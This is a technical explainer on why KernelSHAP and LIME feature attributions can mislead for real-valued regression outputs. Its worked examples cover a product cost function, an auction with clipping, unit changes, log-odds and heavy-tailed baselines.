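# Why Shapley-value and LIME-style surrogate explanations can fail on real-valued model outputs

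## How KernelSHAP and LIME split a prediction into feature contributions

KernelSHAP and LIME are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For example, if a model estimates the price of a flat from its size, floor and distance to the nearest station, either method gives each feature a number for one particular flat, and the user reads that number as the feature's contribution to the estimate. Both methods feed the model altered inputs, record the outputs and fit a linear formula to the results. They don't need access to the model's internals, so they work on a random forest, a neural network or a spreadsheet.

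In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a way to explain "any classifier or regressor", although their worked examples were classifiers of text and images. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) kept LIME's regression but chose its weights so that the coefficients equal Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. They named the general approach SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and this version KernelSHAP.

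Both algorithms run the same way whether the output is a class probability or a price. When the output is a price, the meaning of the feature contributions depends on details that users rarely see, mainly what the algorithm substitutes for a feature it "removes" and which altered inputs it tries.

### Additive explanations

The instance, $x$, is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. It has $d$ features, $x_1$ to $x_d$, and the model's output for it is the real number $f(x)$. An additive explanation is a list of numbers, one attribution $\phi_i$ per feature, whose weighted sum should reproduce the output or come close to it. Lundberg and Lee write it as

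$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i ,$$

where each $z_i$ is a switch: 1 if feature $i$ keeps the instance's value, 0 if something else stands in for it. The formula $g$ is a surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates the original one on some set of inputs.

If $f$ is linear and its features are independent, no algorithm is needed, because Lundberg and Lee's attribution for each feature is its slope times its distance from the average. If the price rises by 5,000 euros per square metre, the flat has 80 square metres and the average flat has 60, size gets 100,000 euros. Comparing the flat with the average one is a choice. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that multiplying the coefficient by the raw value instead (400,000 euros here) implicitly compares the flat with one of size zero.

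A nonlinear model has no such coefficient. The effect of ten more square metres may depend on the floor and the location, so any single number for the effect of size has to be some average over floors and locations.

### From a model to a coalition game

Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees show up each day. Given the profit for every possible subset of employees, the Shapley value assigns each employee a weighted average of the extra profit they bring to the different groups. When the same rule is applied to a model, features take the place of employees. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep the instance's values while the other features get replacement values. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are treated as known.

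Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so the replacements have to come from somewhere. The simplest source is a single baseline, an input $x'$ such as the average flat:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}) ,$$

where the features in $S$ come from the instance and the rest, $\bar S$, from the baseline. More often the user supplies $B$ rows of background data, for example a sample of the training set, and KernelSHAP averages over them:

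$$v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\big(x_S,\, x^{(b)}_{\bar S}\big) .$$

When the coalition is empty, every feature value comes from the background, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output over the background rows. The full coalition gives $v(D) = f(x)$. KernelSHAP divides the difference $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ among the features. People use "baseline" for both the average output $v(\varnothing)$ and the input $x'$.

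Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected output *given* the known values, but approximated it with independent draws like those above because the conditional expectation is hard to compute. Their definition gives conditional Shapley values, while independent draws give marginal ones, and the two differ when features depend on one another.

### The Shapley value

Adding feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ changes the value function by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The size of that change depends on which features are already in the coalition, and the Shapley value averages over the possibilities:

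$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

If the $d$ features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding feature $i$, over all $d!$ orders.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that four properties single this formula out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state them for value functions with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, which subtracting the average output from every $v(S)$ achieves:

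- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(D)$, which here means the prediction minus the average output.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the value of a coalition, both get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that changes no coalition's value gets zero.
- Additivity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions.

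Additivity is the least obvious of these properties, and it is useful in regression. A random forest estimates a price by averaging its trees' estimates, so by additivity each feature's attribution for the forest is the average of its attributions for the trees.

The proof of uniqueness starts with a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are null players and get 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and their attributions must sum to 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity fixes its attributions too. Shapley values therefore split each interaction effect, meaning what a group of features produces only jointly, evenly among the group's members.

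Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. The main one, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition. They also checked whether people divide credit this way, using two stories with numerical outcomes. In one, three men score 5, 4 and 0, and together they earn the highest score in dollars. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, because the first two men split the four dollars that either could have earned alone, and the top scorer gets the fifth. In the other story, a sickness score is 5 with fever alone or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom's Shapley value is 1.

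Lundberg and Lee collected answers from 52 people on the first story and 30 on the second, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. This is decent evidence that the rule matches intuitions about fair division, but the participants knew the whole function. Someone who sees only the attributions of 1 and 1 cannot tell that fever raises the score by 5 on its own and lowers it by 3 when a cough is already present.

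The uniqueness theorem also assumes a given value function $v$, but a model does not come with one. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several value functions in use, show that they give very different attributions, and conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of summarising a fixed $v$. But *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies three choices behind every method of this type: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to summarise the result. Shapley's theorem applies only to the third.

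### KernelSHAP step by step

The Shapley formula requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, which is about a million with 20 features, and each takes one model run per background row. KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. SLDS-LMU's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) Values*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, describes the method in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. Sample coalitions. The algorithm first draws a coalition size, then a coalition of that size.
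2. Build the inputs and run the model. For each coalition, the features in it keep the instance's values and the others take the values of a background row. The algorithm repeats this for every background row and averages the outputs, which gives $v(S)$.
3. Give each coalition its weight.
4. Fit a linear formula to the values $v(S)$, with the on/off switches as inputs.
5. Return the coefficients as attributions.

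What turns an ordinary regression into an estimate of Shapley values is the weight in the third step, the Shapley kernel:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

It favours very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight 0.0014, some seventy times less. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which in practice means that the surrogate must match both exactly. The problem to solve is therefore

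$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{0<|S|<d} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing) .$$

The second constraint is again efficiency, which requires the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the average output. Because the algorithm enforces this, the sum is correct even when the individual attributions are very inaccurate, so a correct sum is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

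If the sampler draws coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel, the regression can treat every draw equally, because the weighting has already happened. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution for that case. Let $z_k$ be the vector of switches for the $k$-th of $n$ draws and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, and define

$$\hat A = \frac1n\sum_k z_k z_k^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac1n\sum_k z_k\big(v(z_k) - v(\varnothing)\big) .$$

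Then

$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - f(x) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right) .$$

The matrix $\hat A$ gives how often each pair of features was present together, and $\hat b$ gives how far the output was above the baseline when each feature was present. The fraction corrects the contributions so that they sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

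KernelSHAP doesn't need to sample when a model has few features. *RelShap* (2026), which describes the sampler from its code, notes that KernelSHAP tries every coalition when the requested number of samples exceeds $2^d - 2$, where $d$ is the number of features. The documentation of SHAP, the Python library, gives the default number of samples as $2d + 2048$. The default of 2,070 samples for 11 features therefore covers all 2,046 coalitions, but with 12 features there are 4,094 coalitions and only 2,072 samples, so KernelSHAP starts sampling. The manual for an R implementation, R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, lists its values as exact for up to eight features, relative to the chosen background data.

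*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies KernelSHAP to financial forecasts, states that the algorithm is exact when it evaluates every coalition and solves the regression without regularisation (a penalty or selection step that drops weak features). Since version 0.47.0, however, the Python SHAP library has by default selected ten features for the regression, so a model with 11 features can lose exactness even when KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition.

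### LIME in outline

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to produce a formula that people can read and that behaves like the model near the instance being explained. They called the second property local fidelity. They set no rule for how the prediction should be divided among the features.

LIME draws samples around the instance, runs the model on each, weights each sample by its closeness to the instance and fits a simple model, usually linear. In symbols, it looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

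$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big) ,$$

where $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ is the bandwidth and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated surrogates. For a text, a sample is the same text with some words missing. For an image, it is the image with some patches greyed out. In both cases $g$ takes on/off switches as its inputs, as in KernelSHAP. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a limited number of features and then fitted the weights by least squares.

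In numerical tables, a sample can take any value near the instance's value. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a typical setup of 200 samples with Gaussian noise, a kernel of width 0.1 and ridge regression (least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients). The standard LIME software also sorts each numerical feature into bins before fitting, which changes the result considerably.

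*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified LIME without bins, which uses Gaussian samples $a$ centred on the instance, equal weights and no penalty. The expected value of coefficient $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(f(a), a_i)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the samples. The paper proves that this equals the model's average slope in direction $i$ over the neighbourhood. For a smooth model, the average slope approaches the slope at the instance as the neighbourhood shrinks.

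Both methods fit a linear formula by least squares, but to different inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) made this precise for KernelSHAP and the on/off version of LIME in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which uses the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve against the model over all inputs. For every explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least that big. If the model is nonlinear, this bound is above zero, so there is no point looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

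### One function, two rankings

Suppose a model computes the cost of an order as unit price times quantity, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The instance is $(3, 2)$, two items at 3 euros each, which cost 6 euros in total. The baseline is $(1, 1)$, one item at 1 euro. The two features have four possible coalitions.

| Features that keep the instance's values | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 1 |
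| price | (3, 1) | 3 |
| quantity | (1, 2) | 2 |
| price and quantity | (3, 2) | 6 |

Adding price first raises the output from 1 to 3, a change of 2, and adding it after quantity raises the output from 2 to 6, a change of 4. Price's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 3. Quantity adds 1 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The two values sum to 5, the prediction minus the baseline output. Equivalently, price alone adds 2, quantity alone adds 1, and the remaining 2 is an interaction that is split evenly between them.

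KernelSHAP's regression gives the same numbers. It has only the two single-feature coalitions left to fit, each with weight $\tfrac12$, so it minimises $\tfrac12(\phi_1 - 2)^2 + \tfrac12(\phi_2 - 1)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 5$. The solution is $\phi_1 = 3$, $\phi_2 = 2$.

Now LIME, without bins and with a very small neighbourhood. It approaches the slopes of the function at the instance. The slope in price is the quantity, 2, and the slope in quantity is the price, 3. (For this particular function the small neighbourhood isn't even necessary. By the result of Agarwal and colleagues, the coefficients are average slopes, and over any Gaussian neighbourhood centred on $(3, 2)$ the average slopes are exactly 2 and 3.)

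KernelSHAP ranks price first and LIME ranks quantity first, and neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things. LIME's numbers are rates. One more euro on the unit price adds 2 euros to the cost, and one more item adds 3. KernelSHAP's numbers are amounts, the shares of a 5-euro difference from the baseline order. Two bar charts labelled "importance" would hide this distinction. Multiplying each LIME slope by the feature's distance from the baseline turns the rates into amounts, 2 × 2 = 4 euros for price and 3 × 1 = 3 euros for quantity. This ranks price first, but the total is 7 euros instead of 5 because the slopes measured at $(3, 2)$ are too steep for most of the way from $(1, 1)$.

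The gap between price and quantity here does not depend on the difference between LIME's weighting kernel and the one Lundberg and Lee emphasize. If we run LIME on the four on/off inputs in the table with equal weights and no penalty, least squares again gives 3 for price and 2 for quantity. Any closeness weighting that treats the two features alike keeps price ahead by exactly 1. The total does change, because equal weights give an intercept of 0.5, so the surrogate returns 5.5 for an order that costs 6.

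*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared LIME and KernelSHAP on real models and reports a rank correlation of 0.90 on images, where both methods switched the same patches on and off. Agreement was lower on tabular data and text. Those comparisons used classifiers, so they don't measure how often the rankings diverge on real-valued outputs.

Sarpong and Commey use the same product function, at the instance $(1, 1)$, to illustrate what they call "disagreement without error". They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline and sampling distribution. By that standard, the reversal above is not informative about the cost formula, which is the same throughout.

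### Three ways to fail

An additive explanation can mislead because of sampling error, because a linear formula does not fit the model, or because the contributions, though exact, measure something other than what the user wants to know. Each of these failures has a different remedy.

Sampling error is the part of an attribution's error that shrinks as the algorithm uses more coalitions or samples. KernelSHAP has none in the order example because it tries all four coalitions. In larger problems it does have sampling error, but the error is manageable. Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. They also ran the method 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset, a classification task, and found that nearly all of the error was random scatter rather than systematic bias. For a variant that is easier to analyse, they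 showed that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many coalitions. Sampling each coalition together with its complement speeds up convergence. Neither larger samples nor this pairing changes the value function, which determines the Shapley values that the estimates converge to.

Even unlimited samples do not fix a poor linear fit. In the order example, KernelSHAP's surrogate is $1 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, which returns 4 for the price-only coalition, where the model's output is 3. The attributions are still the exact Shapley values, but the surrogate predicts poorly when only one feature changes. LIME's surrogate is the plane $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 6$. It is accurate close to the instance, returning 6.50 at $(3.1, 2.1)$, where the true cost is 6.51. At the baseline $(1, 1)$, however, it returns a cost of $-1$. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged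 that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even near the instance, and they suggested measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. A user who sees a poor fit can then try a smaller neighbourhood or a different kind of surrogate.

Neither remedy fixes the remaining failure. Suppose the buyer wants to cut the bill and can either haggle the unit price down by 1 euro or take one item fewer. Haggling brings the cost to 4 euros and taking one item fewer brings it to 3, so taking one item fewer is better. LIME's slopes correctly favor reducing the quantity, but KernelSHAP's attributions of 3 to price and 2 to quantity suggest haggling. These attributions contain no sampling error and are the correct Shapley values for the baseline $(1, 1)$, but they divide the 5-euro difference between this order and an order of one item at 1 euro, which is irrelevant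 to the buyer's choice. An accountant who wants to explain that difference should use the Shapley values, not the slopes. Checking convergence or fit doesn't reveal which method suits the user's question, because the computation is identical for the buyer and the accountant.

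## What changes when the model outputs a number instead of a class

Users of a classifier rarely have to think about what to compare its output with. Someone who asks why a model labelled a photo "cat" wants to know why the label isn't "not a cat", and the model has a decision boundary, the score at which the label changes. A model that predicts a price has no such boundary. For this reason, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) advise against applying explanation methods designed for classifiers to regression models without adapting them, in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*.

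The main proposed adaptation is to have the user supply a reference value, the output to contrast the prediction with. Suppose a model values an item at 1,200 dollars. Its owner may wonder why it is worth more than the usual 1,000, while an insurer may want the whole 1,200 explained. A feature that accounts for most of the first 1,000 dollars may have nothing to do with the last 200.

### Units and sums

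A price also has a unit, and users will read the attributions in that unit. Attributions for a classifier mostly end up as a heatmap or a short list of top features, and Letzgus and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually check only which features are on the list or in what order. When the output is a price or an energy, people can also add up the amounts attributed to one component, or use the amounts to set a price.

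This works only if the attributions sum to a difference the user recognises, the prediction minus the reference value. If the owner's attributions sum to 80 dollars, 120 of the 200 dollars are unexplained. If they sum to 1,200, each one mixes the 200 dollars the owner asked about with the 1,000-dollar reference value. Letzgus and colleagues therefore prefer methods with the efficiency property, such as Shapley values, to methods that return slopes. They add that the right sum is not enough, since anyone can rescale a list of numbers to reach it.

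Removing the features that most support the label "cat" should lower the predicted probability of "cat". But when a model predicts the price of a flat, removing the most important features can raise or lower the prediction, so *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, scores regression explanations by the absolute change in the output.

A regression model also has no natural baseline input to represent "nothing", as a black image reasonably does for a model that detects cats. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, discuss several candidates for a weather model: the average weather for that day of the year, another forecast, or another run of the same forecast. The average of all past states is a common default, but in a system with many variables the average state may never occur.

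### The auction

Letzgus and colleagues use the example of an auction in which the highest bid sets the price, so $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. The bids are 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for 1,100. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders helped raise the price. But the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000 and wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100. The second bidder wasn't willing to pay even 1,000, so intuitively the first bidder alone is responsible.

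With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, meaning no bids, the first bid raises the price by 1,100 if it is added before the second bid and by 200 if it is added after, an average of 650. The second bid raises the price by 900 if it is added before the first and by 0 if it is added after, an average of 450. These averages are the exact Shapley values, and they sum to 1,100.

Subtracting the base price and explaining $f(x) - 1000$ instead of $f(x)$ leaves the Shapley values at 650 and 450. The subtraction lowers the value of every coalition by 1,000, so the differences between coalitions don't change. The prediction is now 100 and the baseline output is $-1000$, which are still 1,100 apart.

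Letzgus and colleagues suggest clipping, which means explaining $\max(0, f(x) - 1000)$. Every price up to 1,000 then counts as zero benefit. The first bid adds 100 and the second adds nothing, whichever is added first, so the attributions are 100 and 0, as the seller expected. KernelSHAP accepts any function, so this takes one extra line of code.

The other option is to leave the output unchanged and pick a baseline where the price is already 1,000. Many baselines meet this condition, and they give different attributions. The table gives the price for each coalition, including a clipped version that never falls below 1,000.

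| Bids that keep their actual values | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 0), clipped | Baseline (1000, 1000) | Baseline (0, 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| first | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| second | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| both | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| **Attributions** | **650 and 450** | **100 and 0** | **100 and 0** | **150 and −50** |

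The last column compares the auction with one in which the first bidder stayed away and the second offered 1,000. Relative to that auction, the second bidder has dropped from 1,000 to 900. This lowers the price by 100 if it happens first and by nothing if the first bidder is already at 1,100, which averages to −50. That number is sensible for this comparison, but the seller had a different one in mind, and "relative to 1,000" doesn't specify which to use. So asking the user for a reference value is necessary but doesn't fully determine the baseline, as Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge. They mention averaging the explanations over a set of baselines whose output equals the reference value, which takes more computation.

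Clipping avoids the choice of a new baseline, but it can distort the explanation. The resulting bias has been called less significant than the bias from picking a new baseline, which is true for the auction but not in general. Suppose a bill is the sum of two items, 900 and 300 euros, and the reference value is 1,000. Neither item alone takes the bill above 1,000, so after clipping only the pair has a nonzero value, 200 euros, and each item gets 100. The original model had no interaction between the items, but clipping created one and hid the fact that one item costs three times as much as the other.

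*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024), a refinement by some of the same researchers, cuts the output into ranges and explains each range separately. Because the parts of the output in each range sum to the original output, any method with the additivity property gives range-by-range attributions that sum to the original ones. For the auction, Shapley values split the first 1,000 of the price into 550 and 450, and the part above 1,000 into 100 and 0, which add up to the original 650 and 450. The first explanation was correct, but it combined the 100 that the seller cared about with the 1,000 that the seller took for granted.

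They tried this on a neural network that predicts the ratings of Spanish red wines. When they explained the prediction for an excellent wine in the usual way, price was by far the most important feature. In the range that separates excellent wines from good ones, price contributed almost nothing, and the other quality-related features together mattered much more. These attributions came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from the baseline. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a neural network layer by layer. On five regression datasets, a score based on hiding features in order of importance improved by 2 to 11% for integrated gradients and by 3 to 51% for relevance propagation.

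### What the experiments tested

Letzgus and colleagues also ran a validation on five small regression problems with 4 to 13 features each: the auction with eight bidders, two other synthetic functions, and two real datasets on diabetes progression and Boston house prices. They wanted to repair relevance propagation, which takes no baseline and so gives the user no direct way to set a reference value. They tried two remedies, retraining the network on the shifted output and rewriting its last layers.

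Exact Shapley values of the clipped output served as the correct answer. Rewriting the layers gave relevance propagation an average error more than 22% lower than rescaling its original attributions did. Retraining lowered the error by 17%. The experiment shows that the remedies approximate clipped Shapley values, but it doesn't test whether those values are what users need. Neither remedy applies to LIME or KernelSHAP, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

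The simple corrections used for comparison are more relevant here, because a KernelSHAP user might well try them. One multiplies every attribution by the same factor to make the total correct. In the auction, this turns 650 and 450 into 59 and 41. The ranking and the sum are right, but a bidder who added nothing to the seller's benefit gets 41. The other correction subtracts an equal share of the reference value from each attribution, which gives 150 and −50. These match the attributions for the baseline $(0, 1000)$ because that column of the table differs from the first only in the value of the coalition with no actual bids, and the Shapley formula spreads any change in that value equally over the features.

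Wind turbine models, which output power in kilowatts, provide more direct evidence about Shapley values. A turbine that doesn't squarely face the wind loses some power. Letzgus (2022), in *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models*, set up an experiment in which this loss was known and compared it with the Shapley value of the misalignment under three baselines: the minimum of every input, the mean of every input, and an "informed" baseline with no misalignment and the air density and turbulence expected at the current wind speed. The informed baseline gave values clearly closest to the true losses. Most earlier studies had used the mean, according to Letzgus and Müller (2023) in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve*.

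A chemistry example in the 2021 work is harder to interpret. The researchers explained SchNet, a neural network that predicts the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms. With a reference value of zero, the explanation assigned much of the energy to the atoms themselves, and bonds of different strength looked alike. After they retrained the network with a reference value based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, the stronger bonds in paracetamol stood out. But retraining also changed the network's predictions. When the researchers stretched one bond in another molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. Some of the difference between the explanations may therefore come from the networks rather than the reference value.

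### How far the contrast with classifiers holds

LIME and KernelSHAP usually explain the probability that a classifier assigns to a class, and that probability is a real number. Neither algorithm has a special step for the decision boundary.

Suppose a bank's model predicts an average default probability of 0.10, and the bank rejects applicants above 0.50. For an applicant at 0.40, KernelSHAP's attributions sum to +0.30. They explain why this applicant looks riskier than average, even though the bank approved the loan. To explain the approval, the bank would need a baseline with an output of 0.50, and it would have as many to choose from as the seller in the auction. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey treat regression and classification alike, because every additive attribution needs a reference point, explicit or implicit, and a classifier is just a model whose output is the score for one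 class.

The decision boundary gives the user a reference value that obviously matters. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than Letzgus and colleagues suggest, because the user still has to use that value.

One could also try to gain the advantage of classification by explaining whether the price exceeds 1,000. The argument against this is that many functions share that boundary. For example, $P^2/1000$ and $\tanh(P - 1000) + 1000$ both cross 1,000 exactly where the price $P$ does. At a price of 1,100, the first is 210 above the boundary and the second is 1 above it, when the true benefit is 100. The seller wants to know the amount above 1,000, which the boundary alone doesn't determine.

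### Why changing the unit is harmless

One might still worry that large numbers such as prices upset a method that people mostly use on probabilities. They don't, because both estimators are linear in the output. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, writes LIME as a weighted ridge regression and KernelSHAP as the same regression with different weights and no penalty. For LIME, collect the sampled inputs in a matrix $Z$, their weights in a diagonal matrix $W$ and the model's outputs in a vector $y$, and subtract the weighted mean from each column of $Z$ so that the intercept drops out. With a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the coefficients are

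$$\hat\phi = (Z^\top W Z + \alpha I)^{-1} Z^\top W\, y .$$

Everything in front of $y$ depends on the samples and the settings, and nothing in it depends on the model. Each coefficient is thus a fixed weighted sum of the outputs. The same is true of KernelSHAP, whose solution in the previous section contains the outputs only as differences from $v(\varnothing)$. For any constants $a$ and $b$, it follows that

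$$\hat\phi(a f + b) = a\,\hat\phi(f) .$$

If a model predicts temperature, switching its output from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every attribution by 1.8. Explaining the probability of "no default" instead of "default" reverses every sign. If a model's prices always lie between 0 and 1 million euros, dividing them by a million gives numbers between 0 and 1, like probabilities. The attributions for the price are exactly a million times those for the scaled numbers, with the same ranking and relative errors, so if the explanation of a price is misleading, the cause must be something other than the output being a price.

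The argument fails if the regression includes an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated and equally scaled inputs, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and drops those smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.5, an effect of 300 euros shrinks to 299.5, but if the model works in thousands of euros, the same effect is 0.3 and disappears from the explanation. A user who changes the unit therefore has to rescale the penalty too. Recent versions of the SHAP library instead keep a fixed number of best-fitting features by default. This selection doesn't depend on the unit, but it breaks additivity, because the features that best fit the sum of two outputs may not be the ones that best fit either output.

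### Outputs without a ceiling

Unlike prices, probabilities can't exceed 1. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so a single extreme output can shift it in proportion to that output's size. When the outputs are probabilities, one sample can shift a coefficient by at most that sample's weight.

A single extreme output can also shift the starting point of a Shapley explanation, which is the model's average output over the background data. Suppose the background data consist of 100 flats. The model values 99 of them at 200,000 euros and the last, a penthouse, at 20.2 million, so the average is 400,000. For a flat that the model values at 300,000, the attributions sum to −100,000. They therefore explain why the flat is cheap, although the model values it higher than 99 of the 100 background flats. If the outputs were probabilities, one row in a hundred could move the average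 by at most 0.01.

This comes from using the mean, which *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) describes as one of several possible summary statistics. The paper proposes a version of SHAP based on medians. The median flat here costs 200,000 euros, so attributions measured from the median would have to sum to +100,000 euros.

Regression calls for more care because of heavy tails and because people tend to read explanations as exact amounts. This doesn't mean that explanations of regression models are generally worse. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that explanation methods agreed more on regression tasks than on classification tasks.

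### Probability or log-odds

A change of unit is a straight-line transformation of the output. Curved transformations behave differently. A standard example comes from classifiers, where users can explain either the probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose a spam filter adds up log-odds. The word "prize" adds 4 and an unknown sender adds 2. On the log-odds scale, these are also the Shapley values, so "prize" gets 67% of the credit whatever the email's baseline log-odds. On the probability scale, the split depends on that baseline.

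| Log-odds at the baseline | Neither | "Prize" only | Unknown sender only | Both | Attributions on the probability scale | Share of "prize" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.622 and 0.241 | 72% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.299 and 0.198 | 60% |

From a baseline log-odds of 0, either cue alone raises the probability most of the way to 1, so the cue added second contributes little and the two get more equal credit. If the baseline is −4, the two cues together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither interaction exists on the log-odds scale, where the effects of the cues add.

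With a single baseline, "prize" always ranks above the unknown sender in this model. With a spread of background data, even the ranking can flip between the log-odds and probability scales. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* shows this with a made-up model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. B exceeds 1.5 in about 6% of the background rows. For an instance where both features are 0, KernelSHAP gives A −0.506 and B −6.0 on the log-odds scale. B's attribution is large because its low value rules out a rare jump of 100. On the probability scale that jump can't be larger than 0.5, and the attributions become −0.113 for A and −0.027 for B, so B's attribution goes from about twelve times A's to about a quarter of it.

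Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out how often this happens in a simple case. Their model adds two independent, normally distributed features to get the log-odds, so each log-odds attribution is the feature's difference from its average. Probability attributions also depend on the features' spread. When both features are exactly average, both log-odds attributions are zero. But if the average log-odds are 1 and the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, the paper's formulas give probability attributions of about 0.07 and 0.02. These are positive because the probability curve flattens towards 1, so low feature values would lower the probability more than equally extreme high values would raise it. Learning that a feature is average rules out both, which raises the expected probability.

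In a simulation of a million instances with these settings, the two scales gave attributions with different signs in 10.7% of cases and different most important features in 5.5%. These differences almost vanished when the features varied very little, because a short stretch of the curve is nearly straight. The researchers advise explaining whichever output the user acts on, so a bank that only accepts or rejects should explain the yes-or-no decision. That seems right, but the decision jumps at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

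Some practitioners prefer log-odds because a probability near 1 barely moves even when the log-odds change a lot. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same 1.7 drop centred on a probability of 0.5 would lower the probability by 0.40. Delaunay tested whether switching to log-odds helps, using language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. Log-odds did not consistently help on natural text. On planted rules whose correct explanation was known, they were better at recovering cues when either one alone was enough, and worse when the cues only worked together.

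This problem also arises in regression, because people often train models on the logarithm of a price. Suppose a good location doubles the price of a flat and a large size raises it by half, so that a 100,000-euro flat becomes a 300,000-euro one. On the log scale, the attributions are 0.69 and 0.41, which correspond to factors of 2 and 1.5. In euros, the Shapley values are 125,000 for location and 75,000 for size. A user who applies each factor separately to the baseline gets 100,000 and 50,000, which add up to 50,000 euros less than the actual increase of 200,000.

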